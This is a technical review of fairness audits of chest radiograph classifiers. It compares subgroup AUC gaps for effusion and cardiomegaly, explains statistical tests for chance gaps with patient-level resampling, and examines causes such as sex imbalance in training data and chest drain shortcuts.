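*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, repeated the CheXpert audit with a different network, ResNet-34. The AUC for Black patients was 0.85 on the original test set and 0.84 after resampling, while the AUC for White patients was 0.86 on both. The pattern in CheXpert therefore doesn't depend on the DenseNet design. When the same network was retrained from different random starting points, its performance figures varied with a standard deviation of about 0.006 in CheXpert and 0.004 in MIMIC-CXR, so a change of 0.01 in a single network's AUC means little.

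### Pleural effusion with foundation models

In their second study, Glocker and colleagues audited the frozen foundation model described at the start, using the same CheXpert test images and the same resampling. They trained three classifiers on its embeddings: a single linear layer, and networks with three and five hidden layers. They compared these with the DenseNet-121 from the first study. The effusion AUCs on the resampled test set were:

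| Classifier | White | Asian | Black | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Foundation model, linear layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Foundation model, three hidden layers | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Foundation model, five hidden layers | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The shortfall of 10.7% to 11.6% for Black patients, which refers to Youden's J, looks much smaller in AUC. For the linear classifier the figures are:

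| Measure | Black patients | Mean of the five groups | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.44 | 0.498 | 11.6% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.832 | 2.6% |
| AUC above the chance level of 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.332 | 6.6% |

Counting only the margin above 0.5 removes part of the difference between the two measures. The shared threshold accounts for much of the rest. At that threshold, the classifier detects 62% of effusions in Black patients with a false positive rate of 17%, and 73% in White patients with a false positive rate of 21%, so the threshold is too high for Black patients' scores. If the scores followed normal distributions like those in the example of groups A and B, the best threshold for Black patients would raise their J from 0.44 to about 0.465, closing about a third of the shortfall in J.

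The shortfall is still larger than the DenseNet's, which was 4.6% in J and 1.8% in AUC. But all groups did worse with the foundation model. Its linear classifier had an AUC three points lower than the DenseNet's for White, Asian and male patients, and four points lower for Black and female patients. A hospital choosing between the two would have more reason to worry about the drop for every group than about the extra point lost by Black and female patients.

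The comparison also cannot show that foundation models in general widen gaps. Training on Stanford images updated all of the DenseNet's weights. The foundation model was never trained on those images, its owners kept its weights frozen, and more than 700,000 of its roughly 800,000 chest radiographs came from India. Any of these differences could have affected the gap, and Glocker and colleagues mention the frozen weights and the Indian images as possible contributors.

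Gupta and colleagues put different classifiers on top of the same frozen foundation model, Rad-DINO, which was trained on chest radiographs without disease labels. The simplest was a linear layer on Rad-DINO's 768-number summary of each image. The next added a hidden layer. The most elaborate, attention pooling, used learned weights to combine information from all parts of the image and from four of Rad-DINO's layers. It had about 38 million adjustable parameters, compared with 0.6 million for the version with the hidden layer.

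They trained on 332,249 MIMIC-CXR images and drew a test set with equal numbers from each demographic group and unchanged disease prevalence. They do not mention matching on age, which Glocker and colleagues did. The effusion AUC was 0.908 for the simplest version, 0.919 with the hidden layer and 0.944 with attention pooling.

For effusion, the plotted deviations of the race and sex groups from the overall AUC stayed about the same in all three versions. Each group's AUC therefore rose by about as much as the overall AUC, which gained 3.6 points, and an audit of gaps alone would have missed the improvement. Changes were less predictable for other findings. For example, attention pooling narrowed the race differences for lung lesions but produced consistently larger ones for pneumonia.

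Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, audited six models trained to match medical images with text, mostly radiographs with their reports. Such a model can detect a finding without further training by comparing the embedding of the image with the embeddings of two phrases, one naming the finding and one stating that there are no findings. The closer match determines the score. On 8,950 images from the MIMIC-CXR test set, the effusion AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.92 across the six models.

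On test images that the researchers had not rebalanced by age or prevalence, differences in AUC were mostly small by sex and race and larger by age. The exception was Asian patients, whose AUC was often well above or well below that of other groups. Sourget and colleagues attributed this to the small number of positive images. These gaps are therefore weak evidence of how well the models serve Asian patients.

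### Cardiomegaly

There is less evidence on cardiomegaly. The first study by Glocker and colleagues analysed only effusion and "no finding", and Gupta and colleagues left cardiomegaly out of their eight labels. The foundation model study covers it, with these AUCs on the resampled CheXpert images:

| Classifier | White | Asian | Black | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
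| Foundation model, linear layer | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Foundation model, three hidden layers | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Foundation model, five hidden layers | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With the DenseNet, AUC is lowest for White patients and highest for men, with a gap of two points. With the linear classifier on the foundation model, White, Black and female patients share the lowest AUC. No group is consistently worst, and the largest gap in any row is three points. Every group's AUC is four to six points lower with the linear classifier than with the DenseNet, a larger difference than any of the gaps between groups.

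Black patients' J for the linear classifier is 0.44 against a mean of 0.45, a shortfall of about 2%. This hides a large difference in the kinds of errors:

| Linear layer on the foundation model | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 19% | 25% |

For effusion, the classifier missed more cases in Black patients than in White patients and gave them fewer false alarms. For cardiomegaly, it missed fewer cases in Black patients and gave them more false alarms. A quarter of Black patients without cardiomegaly got a false alarm, compared with about a sixth of White patients. The DenseNet showed the same pattern, with false positive rates of 25% for Black patients and 18% for White patients. For both findings, scores were higher in the group where the finding was more common in the training images.

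*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes another cardiomegaly classifier, trained on CheXpert Plus, with an overall AUC of 0.85. Its performance differed only slightly across groups defined by the recorded characteristics of patients and images. The researchers then clustered the images using embeddings from a non-medical model. The prevalence of cardiomegaly ranged from 10% to 24% across the recorded groups, but from 8% to 61% across the clusters. Other characteristics may therefore divide these images more sharply than race and sex do.

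In MIMIC-CXR, the main evidence on cardiomegaly comes from the six models of Sourget and colleagues. Two of them reached an AUC of 0.85, and the weakest had 0.55, close to chance. Differences by race and sex were again smaller than those by age, though small gaps mean little in the weakest model because it performs poorly overall. The 2020 audit also found a large age gap in MIMIC-CXR, where true positive rates for cardiomegaly differed by 0.44 between the age groups with the highest and lowest rates, the largest age difference for any label in that dataset.

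### Demographic encoding and the size of the gaps

If race information in an embedding caused the gaps, models that encode race more strongly should have larger gaps. The audits above allow several checks of this.

Glocker and colleagues first applied Banerjee and colleagues' test for demographic encoding, which trains a new final layer to predict race, to the CheXpert disease network. The AUCs were 0.78 for White, 0.80 for Asian and 0.78 for Black patients, each against the rest. A network trained only on ordinary photographs reached 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78, and even one with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. A positive result therefore does not show that a disease classifier learned to encode race during its training, since a new final layer can be trained to predict race from almost any detailed representation of the image.

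They also trained a network to predict findings, race and sex together. It identified race with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 in both hospitals' data, so its embeddings contained information about race. Its effusion AUC for Black patients was 0.86 on the original CheXpert test set and 0.91 on MIMIC-CXR, the same as the ordinary networks' AUCs.

In the foundation model study, Glocker and colleagues examined the embeddings directly using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. They kept the first four directions and compared pairs of groups along each with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions and the probability that a difference that large would arise by chance. They adjusted the results for the number of tests.

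The first three directions also separated images with an effusion from clear ones, so group differences in those directions could affect diagnosis. Of the twelve comparisons (three directions for each of four pairs of groups), ten were significant for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet. Women and men differed in all four directions in the foundation model and in none in the DenseNet. Keeping only one image per patient did not change the conclusion.

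Differences in AUC between subgroups do not closely match the differences in their embeddings. In the foundation model, the embeddings of women and men differ significantly in every direction tested, but the linear classifier has an effusion AUC of 0.83 for both. The embeddings of Asian and Black patients also differ in every direction, and their AUCs differ by 0.04. With thousands of images, the test can detect shifts too small to matter, and a shift affects diagnosis only if the final layer gives it weight.

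Gupta and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they measured race encoding and disease performance in several versions of one model:

| Classifier on frozen Rad-DINO | Effusion AUC | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| Hidden layer | 0.919 | 0.809 |
| Attention pooling, layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2 to 5 | 0.942 | 0.880 |
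| Attention pooling, layers 9 to 12 | 0.944 | 0.951 |

The hidden layer made race harder to predict and attention pooling made it easier, but the deviations for effusion barely changed. Across the other findings, pooling the early layers encoded race more weakly than the other pooling choices but still gave some of the largest differences between groups. Combining layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 encoded race strongly and also gave large differences, so there was no consistent link between how strongly race was encoded and the size of the gaps. This is discouraging for efforts to narrow gaps by removing race from embeddings, though Gupta and colleagues did not try to remove it and only compared versions that happened to encode more or less of it.

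Plotting a classifier's embeddings is a poor way to check whether they encode race or sex. Sourget and colleagues plotted their six models' embeddings along the two main directions of variation and saw no grouping by race or sex, but a small neural network predicted sex from the same embeddings with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.80. Glocker and colleagues also saw no obvious pattern by race in the DenseNet's embeddings, and they warn that visual inspection can miss weak associations.

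### Chance and causes

Most of these audits report a confidence interval for each group's AUC, but the intervals on resampled test sets are misleadingly narrow. Glocker and colleagues computed theirs by bootstrapping, drawing 2,000 random versions of the test set and recording how much the AUC varied. For effusion in Black patients in CheXpert, the 95% interval is 0.85 to 0.88 on the original test set and 0.84 to 0.85 on the resampled one, although both use the same 2,746 images. The interval probably narrows because the bootstrap treats copies of one image as separate images.

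The original intervals reflect the uncertainty better, and they imply a standard error of about 0.008 for the difference in AUC between Black and White patients. The two-point difference for the DenseNet after resampling is therefore about 2.5 standard errors, and the three-point difference for the foundation model is about 3.7. In a single comparison, researchers usually count a difference of more than 2 standard errors as significant.

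These figures are still too high, because the 2,746 images come from 879 Black patients, and images of the same patient resemble each other. If each patient's images together carried as much information as one image, they would fall to about 1.4 and 2.1. The published AUCs are also rounded to two decimals, so a reported difference of 0.02 could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03. The foundation model's lower AUC for Black patients with effusion is probably not due to chance alone, but the DenseNet's might be. All three classifiers built on the foundation model had an AUC of 0.81 for Black patients, but they share the same embeddings and test images, so they are not independent confirmations. Lotfinia and colleagues formally test the difference in AUC between groups for 117 models, but none of these audits does.

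Even a difference clearly larger than chance would not show what caused it. Resampling can balance only the variables that the hospital recorded and the researcher chose to match, which here were race, age and disease. Patients in one group may still have smaller effusions, or more of their images may come from portable machines. The ranking of the race groups for effusion changed with the hospital that supplied the test images and not with the training data, so the test images clearly contribute to the differences.

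Glocker and colleagues were most concerned about label errors, such as those that would arise if doctors misdiagnosed one group more often. Resampling cannot correct these errors because it reuses the same labels. Correcting them would require relabeling the images.

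## Tests for chance differences across many models and hospitals

A classifier can perform equally well for every patient group and still show an AUC gap, because each subgroup AUC is estimated from a limited number of patients and can fall above or below its true value by chance. The gap is zero only if all the estimates are equal.

The size of this chance gap depends on the number of groups and the precision of each estimate. Suppose the true AUC is 0.80 in four groups and each group's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The highest and lowest estimates would differ by 2.06 standard errors on average, or 0.10. With two groups, the average gap would be 1.13 standard errors, or 0.06. An audit may therefore find a larger gap by race than by sex only because there are more race groups and some of them are small.

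Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and computed six measures of disparity, including the gap. All six overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups became more numerous and smaller. They also proved that, on average, the variance between group results exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors.

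A confidence interval for the gap does not reliably show whether the gap is due to chance. The gap in the test set already contains chance variation, and every draw of the usual bootstrap adds more, so the interval lies too high. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with equal performance, the 95% interval for the variance between groups missed the true value of zero in all 1,000 runs. Lotfinia and colleagues found a race gap in AUC of 0.041 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.112) in a classifier for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The interval excludes zero, yet the gap was not significantly larger than expected by chance (p = 0.54 after correction for multiple tests).

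### The standard error of one group's AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC. With A for the AUC and n₊ and n₋ for the numbers of images with and without the finding, it is

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋) }

Q₁ is the probability that two random images with the finding both outscore one without it, and Q₂ is the probability that one image with the finding outscores two without it. Both can be estimated from the data, but Hanley and McNeil found that the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) work well for score distributions of quite different shapes.

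Take a group of 130 images, 30 of them with the finding, and an AUC of 0.80:

- Q₁ = 0.80/1.20 = 0.667, Q₂ = 1.28/1.80 = 0.711 and A² = 0.64.
- The sum in square brackets is 0.16 + 29 × 0.0267 + 99 × 0.0711 = 7.97.
- Dividing by 30 × 100 gives 0.00266, and the square root is 0.052.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 0.10, so the group's true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 images with the finding. Doubling their number lowers the standard error to 0.038, while doubling the number of images without the finding lowers it only to 0.050.

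Hanley and McNeil also showed how to calculate the number of images a study needs. By their method, a study needs about 2,270 images with the finding and 2,270 without it in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.85 and 0.87. If one group is far larger than the other, the smaller one needs about half as many. The 2,746 test images of Black patients in CheXpert come close to that, but only if each image counts as independent evidence.

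### Several images of one patient

A patient with four radiographs, none showing the finding, may get four false alarms or none, so the four results give less information about the group than results from four different patients would. The test sets of Lotfinia and colleagues contain about four images per patient in MIMIC-CXR and three in CheXpert.

When they resampled patients instead of treating each image as independent, the gap expected by chance across the 117 models described below grew by a factor of 1.18 for AUC, 1.44 for the true positive rate and 2.10 for the false positive rate. If the AUC factor applied to the group of 130 images, its standard error would rise from 0.052 to about 0.061 and its margin of error to 0.12.

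The kind of test used strongly affects the false positive rate. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race among the patients 100 times, keeping all images of a patient together, so that any remaining race gap was due to chance. They then counted how often each kind of test gave a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, so a sound test should fall below 0.05 in about 5% of the shuffles.

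| Measure | Tests that resample patients | Tests that count images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| True positive rate | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Counting images instead of patients produced a false discovery in about half of the tests of the false positive rate. For AUC, counting images more than doubled the error rate, and even the test that resampled patients gave slightly too many false discoveries.

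*ROC analysis of clustered data with R*, software from the Cleveland Clinic, implements a method that Nancy Obuchowski published in 1997 for AUCs with several results per patient. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) used a simpler approach, keeping one image per patient when they tested a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR.

One published toolbox compares a model's performance across groups. It compares each group with the patients who differ on every attribute that defines the group, for example women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This requires far fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups, and users don't have to choose which groups to test after seeing the results. The toolbox shuffles group membership many times, recomputes the difference relative to its standard error each time, and counts how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. The threshold for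 significance becomes stricter as the user tests more groups.

Sutariya and Petersen applied it to the "no finding" label with 1,757 test images from five race groups. The groups differed significantly in the share of abnormal images that the network correctly did not call clear, but not in AUC. However, each group has only about 35 clear radiographs among its roughly 350 images. If the AUC is 0.79, the network's average over all labels, the standard error of each group's AUC is about 0.047, so only a large difference in AUC could have reached significance.

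### A test that resamples patients

Lotfinia and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on 117 models. They used nine public encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn images into embeddings. Three had learned from medical images and six from general ones. For each encoder and each of 13 findings, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the frozen embeddings. Each model has one decision threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of the validation images with the finding. The race groups are White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino, whereas most of the earlier audits used samples that left out Hispanic patients.

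The test works as follows:

1. Compute the AUC of each group on the full test set, and take the gap.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the draw has as many patients as the test set. Each patient brings all their images. Do this 1,000 times.
3. In each draw, compute each group's AUC again and subtract that group's AUC on the full test set.
4. Take the highest of these remainders minus the lowest. The 1,000 results show how large a gap chance produces between equally served groups.
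5. Count how many of these chance gaps are at least as large as the observed gap. The share is the p-value.
6. Correct the p-values for the number of models tested.

Suppose Black patients have an AUC of 0.84 on the full test set and White patients 0.89, an observed gap of 0.05. In one draw the values are 0.86 and 0.88. Subtracting the full-test-set values leaves +0.02 and −0.01, so the chance gap in this draw is 0.03. This recentring (step 3) removes the observed gap and leaves only the variation from drawing different patients, which avoids the problem that Lum and colleagues found with ordinary bootstrap intervals.

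The correction in step 6 is needed because, with hundreds of tests, some p-values fall below 0.05 by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the results declared significant. They also reported a critical value for each test, which is the mean of the chance gaps plus 1.645 times their standard deviation. An observed gap above this value has a p-value below 0.05 before the correction. The same procedure applies to the true and false positive rates.

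### Race gaps with the hospitals pooled and apart

Only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race. Lotfinia and colleagues tested the patients of both hospitals together and then each hospital separately. The gaps in this table are medians across the 117 models:

| Race gap | Both hospitals | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: models with a significant gap | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC: observed gap | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.034 |
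| AUC: gap expected by chance | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| False positive rate: models with a significant gap | 117 | 107 | 54 |
| False positive rate: observed gap | 0.210 | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| False positive rate: gap expected by chance | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.029 |

The gap mentioned earlier, 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, is the median for MIMIC-CXR. The figure was 6 for CheXpert and 21 when the hospitals were pooled.

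Pooling test images from several hospitals can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. All 552 Hispanic test patients and three quarters of the 2,082 Black test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, while three quarters of the 1,407 Asian patients came from CheXpert. If a classifier works better on one hospital's images, groups with a larger share of their patients there get a higher AUC, even if race makes no difference within either hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each hospital separately.

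This may not explain all 40 significant gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, the median observed gap in AUC was about the same as in the pooled data (0.060 against 0.059), but the gap expected by chance rose from 0.035 to 0.046 because a single hospital has fewer patients in each group. For example, only 325 of the Asian test patients came from MIMIC-CXR. Some gaps may therefore have lost significance because the test was less precise. In CheXpert, the gap shrank to 0.034, almost exactly what chance would produce.

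Race groups in one hospital may also differ in age and in how technicians took the radiographs, so Lotfinia and colleagues compared the groups within the same X-ray view and age band. They found no significant race gap in AUC in any of these comparisons. But the gap in the false positive rate remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when hospital, view and age were held fixed.

The false positive rates fit the score shift described earlier, in which one group has both fewer false alarms and more missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 models and the lowest true positive rate in 61. Among patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' images without the finding and 28% of White patients'. It caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest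 false positive rate in 68 models and the lowest true positive rate in 69. The gaps in the true positive rate were not significant in either hospital, but that test used fewer images because most findings are uncommon.

### Sex and age

Of the five datasets used to compare AUC by sex, only PadChest, from a Spanish hospital, had significant gaps, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of the eight detect cardiomegaly, and all seven had a higher AUC for women, by 0.023 to 0.036. The eighth detects consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. No sex gap was significant in MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 or VinDr-CXR.

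Seven of the nine encoders showed the cardiomegaly gap, so it is not specific to one network. But the seven models share the same patients and labels, so their results are not independent. In the CheXpert audit by Glocker and colleagues, the AUC for cardiomegaly was 0.01 to 0.02 higher for men than for women. The sex with the higher AUC may differ between hospitals, as the ranking of race groups for effusion does.

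By contrast, the age gap in AUC within hospitals was significant in 64 of the 117 models, so the test can detect sufficiently large differences in ranking. AUC gaps between insurance groups were significant in 59 models, but these groups differed in age. Patients aged 60 or over supplied 81% of the radiographs from Medicare patients and about 30% of those from patients with Medicaid or private insurance. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared insurance groups within age bands, no AUC gap was significant.

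### Replication with 299 more models

All 117 models used encoders that other groups had trained, so Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the tests with their own. They trained 22 encoders on MIMIC-CXR radiographs by three methods: recognising two altered versions of the same image, predicting the findings, and matching images with their reports. They trained some on equal numbers of images from each race category, and some on reports without words for race, sex and age. They also included an encoder with random weights. With one model for each of 13 findings, the 23 encoders gave 299 models.

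Again, no race gap in AUC was significant in either hospital, but the race gap in the false positive rate was significant in 259 models in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. Even the random network, which had never learned from any image, had a median race gap of 0.093 in the false positive rate within hospitals, compared with 0.092 for the public encoders.

Encoders trained by matching images with reports had a higher overall AUC than encoders trained with the other two methods, by a median of 0.043 and 0.048. Their lowest AUC among the race groups was also significantly higher in 36 of 52 comparisons with one method and 40 of 52 with the other. The race gap in AUC did not differ significantly in any comparison.

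### Gaps that the tests could miss

A nonsignificant gap may still be real. The median critical value for the race gap in AUC was 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.065 in CheXpert. The DenseNet-121 and foundation model audits of effusion found race gaps of 0.02 to 0.05, which a test with either median critical value could miss. The sex comparisons are more precise, with a median critical value of 0.035 when averaged over hospitals, so finding no sex gap is more informative.

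Lotfinia and colleagues checked how often their test detects a gap by deliberately making their models worse for one group. They shuffled race among patients again and added random noise to the scores of the smallest race group. With noise half as large as the spread of the scores, the median AUC gap was 0.042, and the test gave a p-value below 0.05 only 25% of the time. With noise as large as the spread, the median gap was 0.078, and the test detected it 64% of the time. These tests used patients from both hospitals, so the chance of detection within one hospital is probably lower.

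The correction for multiple tests makes isolated gaps even harder to detect. Lotfinia and colleagues used 1,000 draws and added one to both counts to avoid a p-value of zero, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. They corrected the 117 models and the 299 replication models together, as one family of 416 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/416, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/416, and so on. A p-value of 1/1,001 first passes at the ninth place, so no model can count as significant unless at least eight others do too. A hospital with no significant results could therefore still have a large gap in one or two models.

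The 416 models were also tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent. If the Black patients in the test set happened to be easier or harder to classify than usual, that would affect most of the models in the same way.

To show that classifiers serve groups equally, researchers would have to set in advance the largest gap they consider harmless and show that the true gap is smaller. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend these equivalence tests but did not run any, and they note that such tests need larger groups of patients.

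The models were also all simple classifiers on frozen embeddings, and networks trained end to end might behave differently. Two of the public encoders had been trained on images that were also in the test sets, but the result was the same without them.

### Comparison with the audits of single models

These results conflict with the audits of single classifiers less than it may seem. Lotfinia and colleagues used the group sizes to re-test the race gaps in AUC that Glocker and colleagues published for the DenseNet-121. For effusion, the gap on the original test sets was 0.02 in both hospitals, while chance would produce an average gap of about 0.01. The corrected p-value was 0.16 in each hospital, or 0.21 after allowing for repeated images. The published AUCs are too imprecise to show whether a gap of that size is real.

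Of 34 AUC gaps between patient groups in nine published studies of medical images, one was significant by Hanley and McNeil's formula and none by a more cautious formula. Of the 49 gaps in true or false positive rates, 36 were significant. In simulations with no true difference between groups, tests based on Hanley and McNeil's formula gave false discoveries in up to 31% of studies, compared with up to 9% for the more cautious formula. But the more cautious formula missed most AUC differences of 0.10.

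The original audits do not seem to have resampled patients. Neither study by Glocker and colleagues mentions resampling by patient, and the DenseNet study stratified its bootstrap samples by label. Their check with a single image per patient covered only the comparison of embeddings, not the AUCs. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* likewise describes 1,000 random samples from the dataset. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026), an audit of pneumonia detection by sex, did resample patients, using 10,000 resamples.

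For AUC, the correction for repeated images is modest, and much smaller than the correction from counting each patient as a single image. If the standard error also grows by a factor of 1.18 on the matched CheXpert test set, the effusion shortfall of Black patients falls from 2.5 to about 2.1 standard errors for the DenseNet and from 3.7 to about 3.1 for the foundation model. These figures do not correct for the many comparisons in the audit. Lotfinia and colleagues did not re-test the foundation model, which is not among their nine encoders.

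Both 0.082 and 0.065 are medians over 13 findings, some of them rare, so neither applies directly to effusion or cardiomegaly. Lotfinia and colleagues show the race gaps for each finding only as colours in a heat map. No model, including those for effusion and cardiomegaly, had a significant race gap in AUC within either hospital. Effusion is common, so its critical value is probably well below the median, and the test would be more likely to detect a gap of 0.05 for effusion than for a rare finding.

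The cardiomegaly result in CheXpert needs more caution. Lotfinia and colleagues used a version of the data that excluded 39,323 images labeled uncertain for cardiomegaly or one of four other findings, so this test would largely miss any group difference in how well the models rank borderline cases.

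## Experiments on the causes of the AUC gaps

Some researchers have tested possible causes of the gaps by changing one at a time and checking whether the gap changed. Their results matter for debiasing because removing information about race or sex from an embedding helps only if the classifier's use of that information causes the gap. Removing it cannot correct wrong labels or add images that the training set lacks.

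### The share of women in the training images

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNet-121 networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The men's and women's sets had the same number of images of each finding, so that only the sex mix varied. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and computed the AUC separately for men and women.

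Networks trained only on men had lower AUCs for women than networks trained only on women, and the same was true with the sexes swapped. Even when the less common sex supplied 25% of the training images, its average AUC across all findings was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Networks trained on a balanced set had about the same AUC for each sex as networks trained only on that sex. The pattern was the same on CheXpert and with two other network designs.

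The article plots results for the 14 findings but looks more closely only at pneumothorax and atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung). It gives no AUC figures for effusion or cardiomegaly. In the CheXpert sample used for the audits above, 41% of the images are of women, which is closer to an even split than the 25% share at which the article found harm.

Later work found that the sex mix explains only part of the gaps. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment on NIH and CheXpert images, using training sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women. Some patients in these collections have more than 80 radiographs and can dominate training, so they kept one image per patient, preferably one with the finding. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each finding.

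In most cases, the sex with more training images did not have the higher AUC, so the sex mix of the training data was not the only cause of the gaps. For pneumothorax in the NIH data, men had the higher AUC even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, women had the higher AUC for pneumothorax.

The evidence on race is less direct. Glocker and colleagues trained one network on images from Boston and another on images from Stanford. Black patients made up a much larger share of the Boston training images, but on Stanford's test images the Boston network did no better for Black patients than the Stanford network. The change of hospital may have offset any benefit of the larger share. Lotfinia and colleagues found that balancing the races when pretraining an encoder also did not narrow the race gap in the false positive rate. The median gap was 0.096 with balancing and 0.089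 without.

When a network performs worse on a group because it was trained on too few of that group's images, the direct remedy is to add more images, which removing sex or race from the embedding does not do.

### Breast tissue

On a radiograph, breast tissue casts a shadow that can hide a lung abnormality or look like one. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), human readers often examine the bases of women's lungs less effectively for this reason. Fluid collects there when a patient stands, so breast shadows could plausibly lower women's AUC for effusion.

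Weng and colleagues tested whether breast tissue causes the sex gap by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, which left only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. They also took pneumothorax networks trained on one of two image collections and tested them on the other. Large sex gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which collection the networks were trained on.

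This experiment cannot show whether breast shadows cause the AUC gaps between the sexes for effusion or cardiomegaly, because the crop also removes much of the heart and the corners where fluid collects. The audits offer better evidence. Women had the higher AUC for effusion in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the opposite of what we would expect if breast shadows caused the gap. For cardiomegaly, the sex with the higher AUC differed between hospitals, whereas a difference in anatomy should favour the same sex everywhere.

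An AUC averaged over many findings can hide such gaps, because a higher AUC for men on one finding can offset a higher AUC for women on another. In *CLARiTy* (2025), which describes a newer type of network, the average AUC on 25,595 NIH test images differed between men and women by only 0.001 to 0.003, although Weng and colleagues found a large sex gap for pneumothorax in the same collection.

If breast shadows did lower women's AUC, it would be because they hide part of the lung in the radiograph, and removing sex from the embedding could not restore that detail.

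### Chest drains, wires and pacemakers

Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain shows on the radiograph, so a classifier can learn to detect it instead of the disease. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, so it may mislead the classifier on other images.

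Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced the sex gap in pneumothorax detection to the chest drain shortcut. They grouped images with similar embeddings into clusters, separately for images with and without pneumothorax, and compared the best- and worst-scoring clusters. Using existing chest drain annotations, including 972 from CheXpert, they found that the classifier gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This was true in both collections and for both sexes.

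Drains were not equally common in men and women:

| Images with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |

The AUC of a classifier that detected only drains gives the likely size of the effect. It would be (1 + share of positives with a drain − share of negatives with a drain) / 2, or 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert. Men without a pneumothorax are more likely than women without one to have a drain, so more of them would get falsely high scores. In the NIH data, drains are more common in men with a pneumothorax than in women with one, which should help the classifier detect it in men. Both differences are in the same direction as the gaps Weng and colleagues found.

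Olesen and colleagues then made drains equally common in men and women in the CheXpert test set. The sex gap in AUC was significant before this change (p < 0.001) but not after it (p > 0.1). These p-values come from comparing ten random splits of the same collection, so they measure consistency across splits, not whether the result would hold at another hospital.

They suspected that heart monitor wires caused the sex gap in atelectasis. Among sampled images without atelectasis, 95% from the worst cluster showed wires, compared with 10% from the best. Among those with atelectasis, 50% from the worst cluster and 99% from the best showed wires. The classifier therefore seems to treat wires as a sign of atelectasis. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled 100 images per cluster themselves. They did not repeat the test with wires equalised between the sexes, so the link between wires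 and the sex gap remains a hypothesis.

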